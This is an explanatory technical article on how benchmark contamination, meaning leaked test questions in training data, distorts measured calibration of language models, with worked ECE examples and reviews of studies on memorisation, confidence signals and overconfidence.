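# How Test-Data Contamination Distorts Measures of AI Model Calibration

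## Confidence, calibration and leaked test questions

A language model can attach to each answer a probability that the answer is correct, which is called its confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually check this on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The check relies on the questions being new to the model, but often they aren't, because most benchmarks are public and developers train language models on text collected from across the web.

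Suppose two models each answer a hundred chemistry questions, with 95% confidence in each answer, and each gets 95 right. Model A's training data contained every question word for word, along with its answer. Model B's contained chemistry textbooks but none of these questions. Both models look perfectly calibrated. Model B's result is evidence about its calibration on new chemistry questions, but model A's is evidence only about questions whose answers it can recall. Model A may also be well calibrated on new questions, but this test doesn't show whether it is.

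### Where the confidence number comes from

There are three common ways to get a confidence figure out of a language model, and they often disagree about the same answer.

Token probability measures a model's confidence by the probabilities it gives to the words or letters of its answer. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to sum to one. If A, B, C and D get 0.03, 0.60, 0.09 and 0.03, the total is 0.75, and the confidence in B is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into a problem with this method because they had told models to reason in writing before answering. Once the reasoning contains a phrase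 like "the answer should be C", the probability of the letter C mostly reflects that phrase.

Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. It can be collected from any model that follows instructions, including those whose developers hide the token probabilities, but it is coarse. On one of their tests, Michael and colleagues found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities fell on such values. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a number written before the model reasons estimates its chance of solving the problem, while a number written afterwards estimates the chance that a particular answer is right.

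Sample agreement estimates confidence without needing a number from the model. The researcher asks the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the sampling, and uses the share of answers that agree as the confidence estimate. Eight matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. For open-ended questions, the researcher also has to decide when differently worded answers count as the same.

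A calibration score therefore always applies to a particular confidence signal, such as token probabilities or stated confidence. In the three models for which Michael and colleagues could compare the two, token probabilities were higher than stated confidence and, in most cases, worse calibrated.

### From confidence to a calibration score

Written out, calibration is the condition that, for every confidence level p,

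$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test has enough answers to check every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence with the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and bins where the model is overconfident lie below it.

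Two numbers condense the picture. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

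Here n is the number of answers, M the number of bins, and n_m, acc_m and conf_m the size, accuracy and mean confidence of bin m. A constructed test of 100 questions, with three bins, goes like this:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
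| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.095. Mean confidence over the whole test is 0.765 and accuracy is 0.75, so the signed gap is only +0.015. Underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels most of the overconfidence elsewhere in the signed gap, so the ECE and the signed gap should be reported together.

Finlay and colleagues note that a model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. This model, for example, would have had an ECE of zero if it had assigned a confidence of 0.75 to all one hundred of its answers.

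Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. Average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, a signed gap of 9 points. The gap depended strongly on difficulty, with models most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

### What counts as a leaked question

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Items that were in the data are called leaked, and the rest clean. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) instead counts any leaked information that signals the correct label of a test example. Items leak in quite different forms, so the definition affects which ones count as leaked.

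The simplest form of contamination is a test question that appears in the training data with its answer. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of filtered web text for training models, for questions from 24 benchmarks. When they found a question nearly verbatim, the correct answer appeared with it in the benchmark's own format 83% of the time.

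In another 11% of the matches, the question appeared without its answer. That share was 30% in a raw web crawl from January 2025. Seeing only the question could make its wording familiar to a model without giving it an answer to recall, so in principle it could raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a controlled study of machine translation, separates these cases by adding the complete example, only the sentence to translate, or only the finished translation to the training data.

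Paraphrases are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, look for "semantic duplicates", training examples that may be worded entirely differently from a test item but share so much of its logic that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, would add translations and online discussions of a question to the list of contamination that is hard to find.

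In the loosest form of leakage, the training data contains the source material for the questions. How much this helps a model depends on what the source contains. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the training data included the source texts for three benchmarks but not the inspected question-and-answer pairs, and argues that the model gained only background knowledge. The source reveals much more in LifeEval, a test that Michael and colleagues built. In this test, a model guesses a person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within a given number of years of the actual age. The true probabilities come from public US life tables, so a model that has learned the tables has in effect learned the answers. An AI judge found clear use of specific table values in 533 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 751 responses and in none of Claude Haiku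 3's.

Leakage also varies by exposure, meaning how often a test item or its source appeared in a model's training data. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how exposure affects accuracy, using models whose developers had deliberately planted test questions in the training data. They built tests from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, so that 30% of the items were leaked. The raw score differed from the uncontaminated score by about 2 points when each leaked item appeared once in training, 6 points when it appeared 16 times, and 13 points when it appeared 64 or more times. Finding a single copy of an item in the training data therefore doesn't show that the score is badly wrong.

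### Leaks in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Training runs in stages, and test questions can get into any of them. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text mostly from the web, which includes test questions people have posted. Filtering for quality can make this worse. Developers often score web pages with a classifier and keep the highest-scoring ones, and exam questions with tidy answers score well. In an experiment in *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of English-French models, the classifier used to build the DCLM-baseline dataset ranked all the planted MMLU questions in its top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make such questions roughly twenty times as common in the filtered data. *Gaperon* also reports that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model whose data included DCLM-baseline, compared with 1% for OLMo-2's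 predecessor.

Fine-tuning consists of the shorter training stages after pretraining, in which developers train the model on worked answers, on preferences between answers, or by rewarding correct answers. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, so a leaked test question makes up a larger share of the data. Fine-tuning examples also often have the same format as a test. Pretraining and fine-tuning affect confidence through different training signals, so a finding about leaks in one may not apply to the other.

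Recent measurements suggest that leakage is common in both pretraining and fine-tuning data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full and had already screened for test questions. They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the test problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. This figure is a lower bound, since the search covered only 1% of the pretraining text. In the reinforcement-learning data, which is used in fine-tuning, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of a thousand logic puzzles. The developers have since fixed the ZebraLogic leak.

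Much lower figures are also reported, but most of them don't measure the share of test items that leaked. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper by the developers of a family of open models, reports benchmark matches in at most 0.026% of the training documents in any of their datasets, with the highest rate in fine-tuning data. In a fine-tuning set of a million documents, that rate would amount to 260 documents, enough to contain every question in a 250-item test.

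### The ECE that gets reported and the ECE that a user needs

When a benchmark contains both leaked and clean items, "the model's ECE" can mean three different things.

| Quantity | Whose confidence | On which items |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | The released model | All items, leaked and clean together |
| Clean-item ECE | The released model | Clean items only |
| Counterfactual ECE | A model with the same training, minus the test items | All items |

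Developers normally report the pooled ECE because they can compute it without knowing which questions leaked. Wei and colleagues set out the same three quantities for accuracy, and the distinction applies unchanged to calibration.

Consider what a user does with confidence in deployment. A hospital or a law firm might let a model's answer through when its confidence is above 0.9 and send the rest to a person. The rule is safe only if answers above 0.9 are right at least nine times in ten on the questions that staff will actually ask, and nearly all of those are absent from the training data. The pooled ECE averages over a mixture of recalled and worked-out answers that the user will never meet again, and depending on the mixture it can come out too low or too high. The clean-item ECE describes the right model on the right kind of question. The counterfactual ECE describes a slightly different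 model, but one that had to work out every answer on the test. (A user whose own questions are widely copied on the web is an exception. For that user some recall is part of normal service.)

The clean-item ECE is much the easier of the two useful quantities to obtain, because it needs only a reliable list of what leaked. But leaked items are rarely a random sample. If the hard questions leaked, the clean remainder is easy, and the score describes the model's behaviour on easy questions. Wei and colleagues simulated this problem for accuracy on MMLU. With hard items leaked and heavily duplicated, the raw score was off by 29 points, and giving less weight to the suspected items still left an error of 22 points.

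Calibration should be at least as sensitive to this, because overconfidence depends strongly on difficulty. On the hardest LifeEval questions, models' stated confidence was 34%, while the true probability was about 10%. On the easiest, their stated confidence was 80%, while the true probability was 92%. The effect seems to appear when Michael and colleagues restrict LifeEval to responses that show no sign of the life tables. GPT-o3's ECE rises from 0.029 to 0.050, on only 36 questions where its score is also 12 points lower. Llama-3.1-70B's ECE falls from 0.185 to 0.093, on 238 questions where its score is 13 points higher. Most likely, the GPT-o3 subset was harder than the full test and the Llama subset was easier, and difficulty accounts for a good part of both changes.

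The counterfactual ECE avoids this problem because the items stay the same, but it requires training a second model. The Hubble models that Wei and colleagues used come in pairs, one trained with planted test questions and one without, but hardly any commercial developers release such pairs.

The clean-item ECE and the counterfactual ECE can also differ when leakage is perfectly random, because training on some items of a benchmark can change a model's answers to the others. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a set of murder-mystery puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to 87% on the half left out of this fine-tuning, but stayed near chance on a different detective benchmark. They regard such gains as a distortion of the score, whereas Wei and colleagues treat spillover as part of generalisation and don't correct for it. Which ECE is more useful depends on the questions a user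 plans to ask. The clean-item ECE, which includes spillover, is better for someone with more puzzles of the same kind, while the counterfactual ECE is more informative for other kinds of reasoning because it describes a model with no special practice on those puzzles.

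## Why confidence matches accuracy on items a model was trained on

Developers pretrain language models by minimising a loss called cross-entropy, and they use the same loss in much of fine-tuning. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Lowering this loss also tends to bring confidence into line with accuracy, but only on the data that the loss covers. If that data includes the test questions, a good calibration score on them is roughly what training should produce anyway. (The argument applies to token probability, which the loss acts on directly, and not necessarily to stated confidence.)

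### Miscalibration keeps the training loss too high

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means that if an outcome happens 90% of the time, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.9. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option training questions with a confidence of 0.7 each and gets 900 right. Its average loss is

$$0.9 \times (-\ln 0.7) + 0.1 \times (-\ln 0.3) = 0.441$$

If the model gave the same answers with a confidence of 0.9, its loss would be 0.325. At 0.95, the loss would be higher, at 0.346. So this underconfident model could lower its training loss just by raising its confidence from 0.7 to 0.9, without learning anything about the individual questions. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to lower its loss, so it should make this simple correction. The same reasoning applies to an overconfident model.

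In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved the general version for outcomes with two possible values. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its confidence would lower its expected loss. In a calibrated model, outcomes predicted with confidence v happen a share v of the time. A proper loss for those predictions is lowest at v, so replacing v with another value wouldn't lower it. In a miscalibrated model, replacing each confidence level with the actual frequency at that level lowers the loss.

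Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. It considers only gentle remappings, which adjust nearby confidence levels by similar amounts. Let G be the most that a gentle remapping can take off the squared error, which is another proper loss. Let s be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. Then

$$s^2 \le G \le 2s$$

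For example, if no gentle remapping reduces the loss by more than 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. A similar pair of bounds holds for cross-entropy.

Training can only find a remapping that the model can compute. Logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve, sometimes can't compute the one it needs. In a counterexample from the same paper, one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The right prediction is 0.5 where they overlap and 0 or 1 elsewhere. No S-shaped curve has that form, so logistic regression is miscalibrated even at its lowest possible loss. Deep networks are much more flexible, since a few extra layers can compute a wide range of gentle remappings. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation of why many modern networks are well calibrated, not as a proof that training always calibrates them.

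Calibration also depends on which data the loss averages over. Older image classifiers trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them exactly, so a low training loss did not guarantee a low loss on new images. When a model sees an enormous dataset about once, the two losses are nearly the same, and Błasiok and colleagues expect calibration to carry over to new data. But if such a dataset contains many copies of a test question, the model's loss on that question can fall far below its loss on a new question of the same kind.

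This argument has a gap for leaked questions, because the theorem covers the training data as a whole and a benchmark is a tiny part of it. A model could be underconfident on a thousand leaked questions and very slightly overconfident on millions of other predictions at the same confidence levels. The errors would cancel, so no remapping of confidence alone would lower the loss. Explaining calibration on the leaked questions requires examining how a model memorises each one.

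### One question with many copies

If every copy of a four-option question in the training data gives B as the answer, each training step on that answer pushes up the model's internal score for B in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current probability of B. It also pushes down the scores for the other options in proportion to their own probabilities. The push on B shrinks from 0.8 when p is 0.2 to 0.01 when p is 0.99, but it never reaches zero, so p approaches 1 with enough copies. The figures below are invented to illustrate this rise.

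| Copies seen | Probability of B | Highest other option | Answer | Confidence | Confidence minus correctness (1 or 0) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 | Wrong | 0.40 | +0.40 | 1.61 |
| A few | 0.45 | 0.30 | Right | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.80 |
| More | 0.80 | 0.10 | Right | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Many | 0.99 | 0.005 | Right | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. If a whole benchmark of leaked questions moved through these stages together, accuracy would jump to 100% as soon as the right options became the most probable, but confidence would climb gradually. After a few copies, accuracy would be 100%, mean confidence 45% and ECE 0.55. Partial memorisation can therefore make a model badly underconfident on leaked questions before further copies make its calibration nearly perfect. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) show more generally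 in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* that once a model gets every training item right, each bin has an accuracy of 1, so the training ECE is 1 minus the mean confidence, however the bins are drawn.

All this assumes that the training copies give the right answer, because training fits confidence to whatever answers the training data contains. If a widely copied web page gives C and the benchmark's answer key has B, confidence approaches 1 while accuracy stays at 0. If eight copies in ten give B and two give C, the loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.8. The model would then answer the question correctly on every test, but with a confidence of only 0.8.

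### Training ECE and test ECE in image classifiers

The clearest measurements of calibration on training items come from image classifiers. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the calibration error on new images into two parts:

$$\text{Test ECE} \le \text{Training ECE} + |\text{Test ECE} - \text{Training ECE}|$$

This inequality is true of any two numbers, so it is informative only when combined with two empirical claims about its parts. The first is that training ECE is close to 0 in most settings, even while a network still gets many of its training images wrong. The second is that test and training ECE differ by no more than test and training error rates do. If both hold, a network with similar error rates on new images and training images is also well calibrated on new images.

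The experiments mainly used the car and truck images from CIFAR-5m, a dataset with five million small synthetic training images. In one condition, networks saw the same 10,000 images 100 times each. In the other, a network saw a million different images once each. The amount of training was the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of repetition.

Early in training, a network in the repeated condition was well calibrated on both training and test images, with ECE below 0.05 on each, although it still got more than 20% of the test images wrong. After about a thousand training steps, training and test ECE diverged. By the end, training error and training ECE were approaching 0, while the network was overconfident on new images and its test ECE was close to its test error. In the condition with fresh images, test ECE stayed low throughout.

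Test ECE ends up near the test error rate because the network's confidence in its answers rises to almost 1. Nearly all the answers then fall into one bin, where the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is roughly the error rate. If a network gives every answer a confidence of 1 and gets 10% of new images wrong, its ECE is 0.10.

A contaminated language model combines both conditions. It sees most of its pretraining text about once, like the network with fresh images, but it may see a popular benchmark question hundreds of times. By analogy, its confidence could match its accuracy reasonably well on most text, and far better on the repeated questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. The analogy is limited because Carrell and colleagues trained their networks from scratch to sort images into two classes or, in an appendix, ten. They also state both claims informally and acknowledge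 that neither holds universally.

More recent results support the same final outcome but show that the training process leading to it is more complicated. Morosini and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the standard CIFAR-10 photographs. The network classified every training image correctly with each of two common training algorithms, SGD and AdamW.

| Algorithm | Training accuracy | Training ECE | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
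|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100% | 0.000 | 75.2% | 0.081 |
| AdamW | 100% | 0.000 | 80.7% | 0.061 |

An evaluator who unknowingly tested the SGD network on its training images would report perfect calibration. The network's test ECE of 0.081 is well below its test error of 24.8%, so it was less extreme than the 2022 networks. It still fits Carrell and colleagues' second claim.

Their first claim needs more qualification. Morosini and colleagues followed a smaller network step by step and found that training ECE started low, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, with several training algorithms and learning rates. So it is safer to assume a low training ECE for items that a network has thoroughly memorised than for items it is still learning.

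### Planted questions in a language model

Most studies that plant test questions in a language model's training data report accuracy or loss, and not calibration. An exception is a small experiment by Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*. For each of five benchmarks, they put 50 questions with their answers into the training data and held back another 950. They also changed the loss so that they could vary the pressure to memorise:

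$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{sharpened}}$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is cross-entropy after dividing the model's internal scores by 0.1, which exaggerates the differences between them. At α = 0 training is normal, and a higher α puts more weight on the sharpened term.

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the intervention worked as intended for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. As α rose from 0 to 0.6, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.2% on the planted questions but only from 63.2% to 64.8% on the others. Zhang and Emami also report that ECE on ARC-Easy fell slightly, from 0.087 at α = 0 to 0.082 at 0.3 and 0.079 at 0.6.

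This is weak evidence that memorisation improves measured calibration, although it looks direct. Zhang and Emami don't state whether the ECE covers the planted questions, the held-back ones or both. If it covers all 1,000, the planted questions are only 5% of the total. If it covers just the 50 planted ones, a single answer changing from wrong to right could move the ECE by up to 0.02, more than twice the reported fall. They also don't name the model, the confidence signal or the number of bins behind these figures. The paper also gives GPT-2 Small's accuracy on unplanted ARC questions at α = 0 as 63.2% in one table and 45.8% in another.

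Even with those details, the three ECE figures would show the effect of changing the loss, not the difference between leaked and clean questions, because the planted questions were in the training data at every setting, including α = 0.

That change is also a poor stand-in for extra copies of a question. Suppose there are two options, and the right one has a probability of 0.62 before sharpening and 0.99 after. The sharpened term pushes hard towards the right option while the wrong one is ahead, but only weakly once the right one leads. Under ordinary cross-entropy, extra copies would keep pushing the probability from 0.62 towards 1, so their effect on calibration could easily differ.

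### Memorisation and confidence on new questions

Memorising training items can also change a model's confidence on questions it has never seen. Once a model gets all its training items right, training can lower the loss further by scaling up the model's internal scores on all questions. For example, if a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.80 on two-option questions, doubling the scores raises that to 0.94. The loss on a training item it gets right falls from 0.22 to 0.06. The model's answers to new questions stay the same, so its accuracy is unchanged. If it was right on 80% of them, it goes from perfectly calibrated to overconfident by 14 percentage points.

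When the model gets a training item wrong, the loss pushes it back towards the right answer. Morosini and colleagues point out that nothing corrects the model in this way on new items. It can become more and more certain of a wrong answer to a new item while its training loss keeps falling.

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, observed this kind of overconfidence in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems, and compared the model after three passes through the data with the model after ten. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, was almost the same.

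| Passes through the training data | GSM8K accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.145 |
| 10 | 76.4% | 0.204 |

After ten passes, most of the model's answers had a confidence above 0.9. This version was more accurate than the one with three passes, but worse calibrated. Its perplexity on the GSM8K reference solutions, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, was also about 4.5 times as high. Cross-entropy training explains this pattern, because every pass raises the probability of the one solution in the training data and lowers that of all the alternatives, including other valid ways to reach the same answer. The model can still reach the right answer one way, but it gives very little probability to any other.

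For these ECE figures, Ruan and colleagues measured confidence as the average token probability over a whole written solution, so this measure reflects the model's certainty about wording as well as about the answer. They don't name the test set used for the figures, although they do name GSM8K for the accuracy comparison.

Fine-tuning a model on material it has already mastered can also produce this effect, as repeated passes do. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different mixtures of known and unknown questions. Datasets with more known questions led to worse calibration on the test set, and the same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks.

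The training curves show how this happened. When the model was trained only on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising, whereas the two rose together when it was trained only on unknown questions. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well after training on known questions, averaging above 85% on both. Wang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.77 after training on known questions and 0.85 after training on unknown ones.

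A question can be known without having leaked, because the model may have learned the underlying fact from an encyclopedia. But a question that the model memorised in pretraining would also count as known if it appeared again in fine-tuning, so leakage at both stages could encourage overconfidence on new questions.

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing how questions the model already knew were used in training. Their method, CogCalib, uses a low loss to identify these questions and adds a penalty on them to slow the growth of confidence. For Llama3-8B, this cut ECE by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning, without hurting accuracy. Deleting known questions was less reliable. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one benchmark but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Known material therefore seems to contribute to overconfidence, but its proportion isn't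 the only factor.

These results don't apply directly to a small leak in pretraining, because in both studies the memorised or known material made up a large part of the fine-tuning data, and often all of it. A few hundred test questions scattered through trillions of tokens would probably affect a model's confidence on everything else much less, even if the model memorised them all.

### Copies, model size and later training

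How close a leaked question gets to the last row of the earlier table depends first on how many copies of it are in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on web text with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Scores stayed near those of models trained without the test set at up to 10 copies, then jumped towards the maximum at around 100.

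The loss on the reference solutions fell after far fewer copies. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that models of this kind could reach on the test set with unlimited computing power and no contamination. A single copy took almost all the models below that limit. The estimated limit was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316 copies. If these are average losses per token, they correspond to typical token probabilities of about 3% and 97%. So with enough copies, both the score and the probability of the memorised text approach 1, as expected from the cross-entropy argument.

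The score improves later than the loss because the answers are long. A model that gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.95 has only a 0.6% chance of reproducing the whole solution when it samples from those probabilities. The multiple-choice example showed the reverse, with accuracy reaching 100% long before confidence did. On long solutions, token probabilities could be high while most final answers are still wrong. This might appear as overconfidence on partly memorised problems, but Schaeffer and colleagues measured only scores and losses.

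The number of copies needed to change scores also varies between experiments. In Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, a single copy shifted accuracy slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues' models needed far more copies before their scores moved much, but those models had at most 344 million parameters and had to produce full solutions, which is harder than picking a letter. There is therefore no general threshold below which copies are harmless.

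Larger models memorise more from the same exposure. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, a given number of copies reduced the loss by a larger factor in larger models. In Zhang and Emami's, accuracy on planted questions rose about twice as steeply with α in the largest model as in the smallest. When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 for many passes, perplexity on new problems rose faster in the larger models. Larger models may therefore look better calibrated on leaked questions and, after heavy fine-tuning, become more overconfident on new ones, but none of these size comparisons measured ECE.

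Later training can undo some of the memorisation. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed and used up to 16 times as much fresh text, the loss on the test set fell for lightly contaminated models but rose for heavily contaminated ones. The effect reversed at 32 copies for models with 34 million parameters and at one copy for models with 93 million. So larger models gained more from each copy, but they also lost that advantage more readily with more fresh text.

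Fine-tuning on related problems had a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems. Test loss fell for models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, did not change for those trained on 10, and rose for those trained on more. The heavily contaminated models still learned something useful, because in most cases their loss fell on versions of the problems with new numbers. But they also forgot the memorised solutions, which raised their test loss more than the learning lowered it.

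As a model forgot a multiple-choice question, it would move back up the rows of the earlier table. Its confidence could drop from 0.99 to 0.80 and then to 0.45 while its answer stayed right. If a benchmark leaked early in pretraining, the model's accuracy on it could therefore still be inflated at release, even though its confidence on the leaked questions would be too low.

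## How token probabilities, stated confidence and sample agreement respond to leakage

A leaked question can change one confidence signal and leave another almost unchanged. Suppose a model has memorised that the answer to a four-option question is B. The letter B has a probability close to 1, because training on the question raised it directly. If the model answers ten times, it will write B nearly every time, so sample agreement is also close to 1. But the leaked text didn't include a confidence level, so when a researcher asks how sure the model is, it may write 80% because that is what it writes for most questions. On a set of such questions, the model would look well calibrated by token probability but underconfident by stated confidence.

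### Token probabilities on memorised problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared token probabilities on leaked and new maths problems for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. To check for leakage, they gave the models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The tests included MATH-500, a widely copied set of 500 competition problems, and a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after the models' release.

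| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% |

The first column is strong evidence of leakage, since mathematical skill alone would not let a model work out the exact wording of so many problems. The second column is less informative for Llama3.1-8B, which solved only 1.6% of the problems in this set-up even when it saw the full text. Its instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison, solving 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% and 53.6% respectively.

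Wu and colleagues gave the model 100 MATH-500 problems and 100 new arithmetic problems, which were random ten-step expressions, and recorded the probabilities of the number tokens in its answers. The probabilities were consistently high on MATH-500 but scattered on the new problems, where 0.5 was typical.

This is what cross-entropy training should produce, but leakage isn't the only difference between the two sets. An answer in the arithmetic set can be a long decimal such as 6490.42220471333, while a MATH-500 answer may be 7. A model that had seen neither set would still assign the long decimal a lower probability. Wu and colleagues also don't separate the probabilities of right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the model was better or worse calibrated on MATH-500.

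Reinforcement learning can further raise the probabilities of memorised answers, even when the rewards are random. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 but did not meaningfully improve it on the ten-step arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trace this to a limit in the training algorithm, which pulls a token's probability back when it has moved more than 20% up or down. A token with probability 0.5 can cross both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the effects of random rewards roughly cancel. A token at 0.85 can cross the lower limit of 0.68 but not the upper limit of 1.02, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the algorithm only ever pulls it upwards. The same argument would apply to a wrong answer memorised with high probability.

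High confidence on a leaked item also depends on the prompt resembling the training text. When Wu and colleagues wrapped the truncated problems in Qwen's official chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on them fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a leakage test based on a related effect. Adding other examples from the same dataset to a prompt usually raises a model's token probabilities on unseen data but lowers them on memorised data, probably because the extra text disrupts recall. Two evaluators could therefore measure different confidence on the same leaked benchmark if they format its prompts differently.

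### Written reasoning and sample agreement

When a model reasons in writing, it first produces some reasoning r and then an answer. The overall probability that it answers B is

$$\Pr(B \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{r} \Pr(r \mid \text{question})\,\Pr(B \mid \text{question}, r)$$

Leakage mostly acts by making the model likely to write reasoning that leads to the memorised answer. But the probability of the final letter is conditional on the reasoning the model has already written, so it doesn't measure how likely that reasoning was. If the reasoning already names an answer, the letter's probability will be close to 1 on both leaked and new questions.

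In a constructed example, B is the correct answer to two questions, one new and one leaked. On the new question, the model reasons its way to B in 60% of its attempts and to C in the other 40%. On the leaked question, it reaches B in 95% of attempts. In every attempt at either question, the final letter has a probability of 0.99.

| Question | Token probability of the final letter | Sample agreement | Chance that one answer is right |
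|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.99 | about 0.60 | about 60% |
| Leaked | 0.99 | about 0.95 | about 95% |

By token probability, the model is overconfident by 39 points on new questions and by 4 points on leaked ones. Leakage improves its measured calibration by raising its accuracy, while its token probability stays the same. Sample agreement does change with leakage, because it estimates an answer's total probability across all the ways the model could reach it.

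*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that preventing models from writing certain phrases in their reasoning changed the probability of their answers. The phrases that raised confidence included "maybe" and others that suggest several possibilities without settling on one. A final token probability therefore depends partly on how the model phrases its reasoning, which makes it a poor guide to whether a question leaked.

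Sample agreement should rise on leaked items because one continuation takes most of the probability when a model has memorised the output. Reddy and Karmakar describe detection methods that look for this peak in probability. Direct measurements of agreement on leaked questions are scarce, but Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures give a rough bound. On the truncated MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's recall was fairly stable under sampling but far from perfect. The model got 53.6% of the problems right when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled 16 answers per problem, 45.5% of them were right on average. So on the problems it got right the first way, at most about 85% of the sampled answers can have been right.

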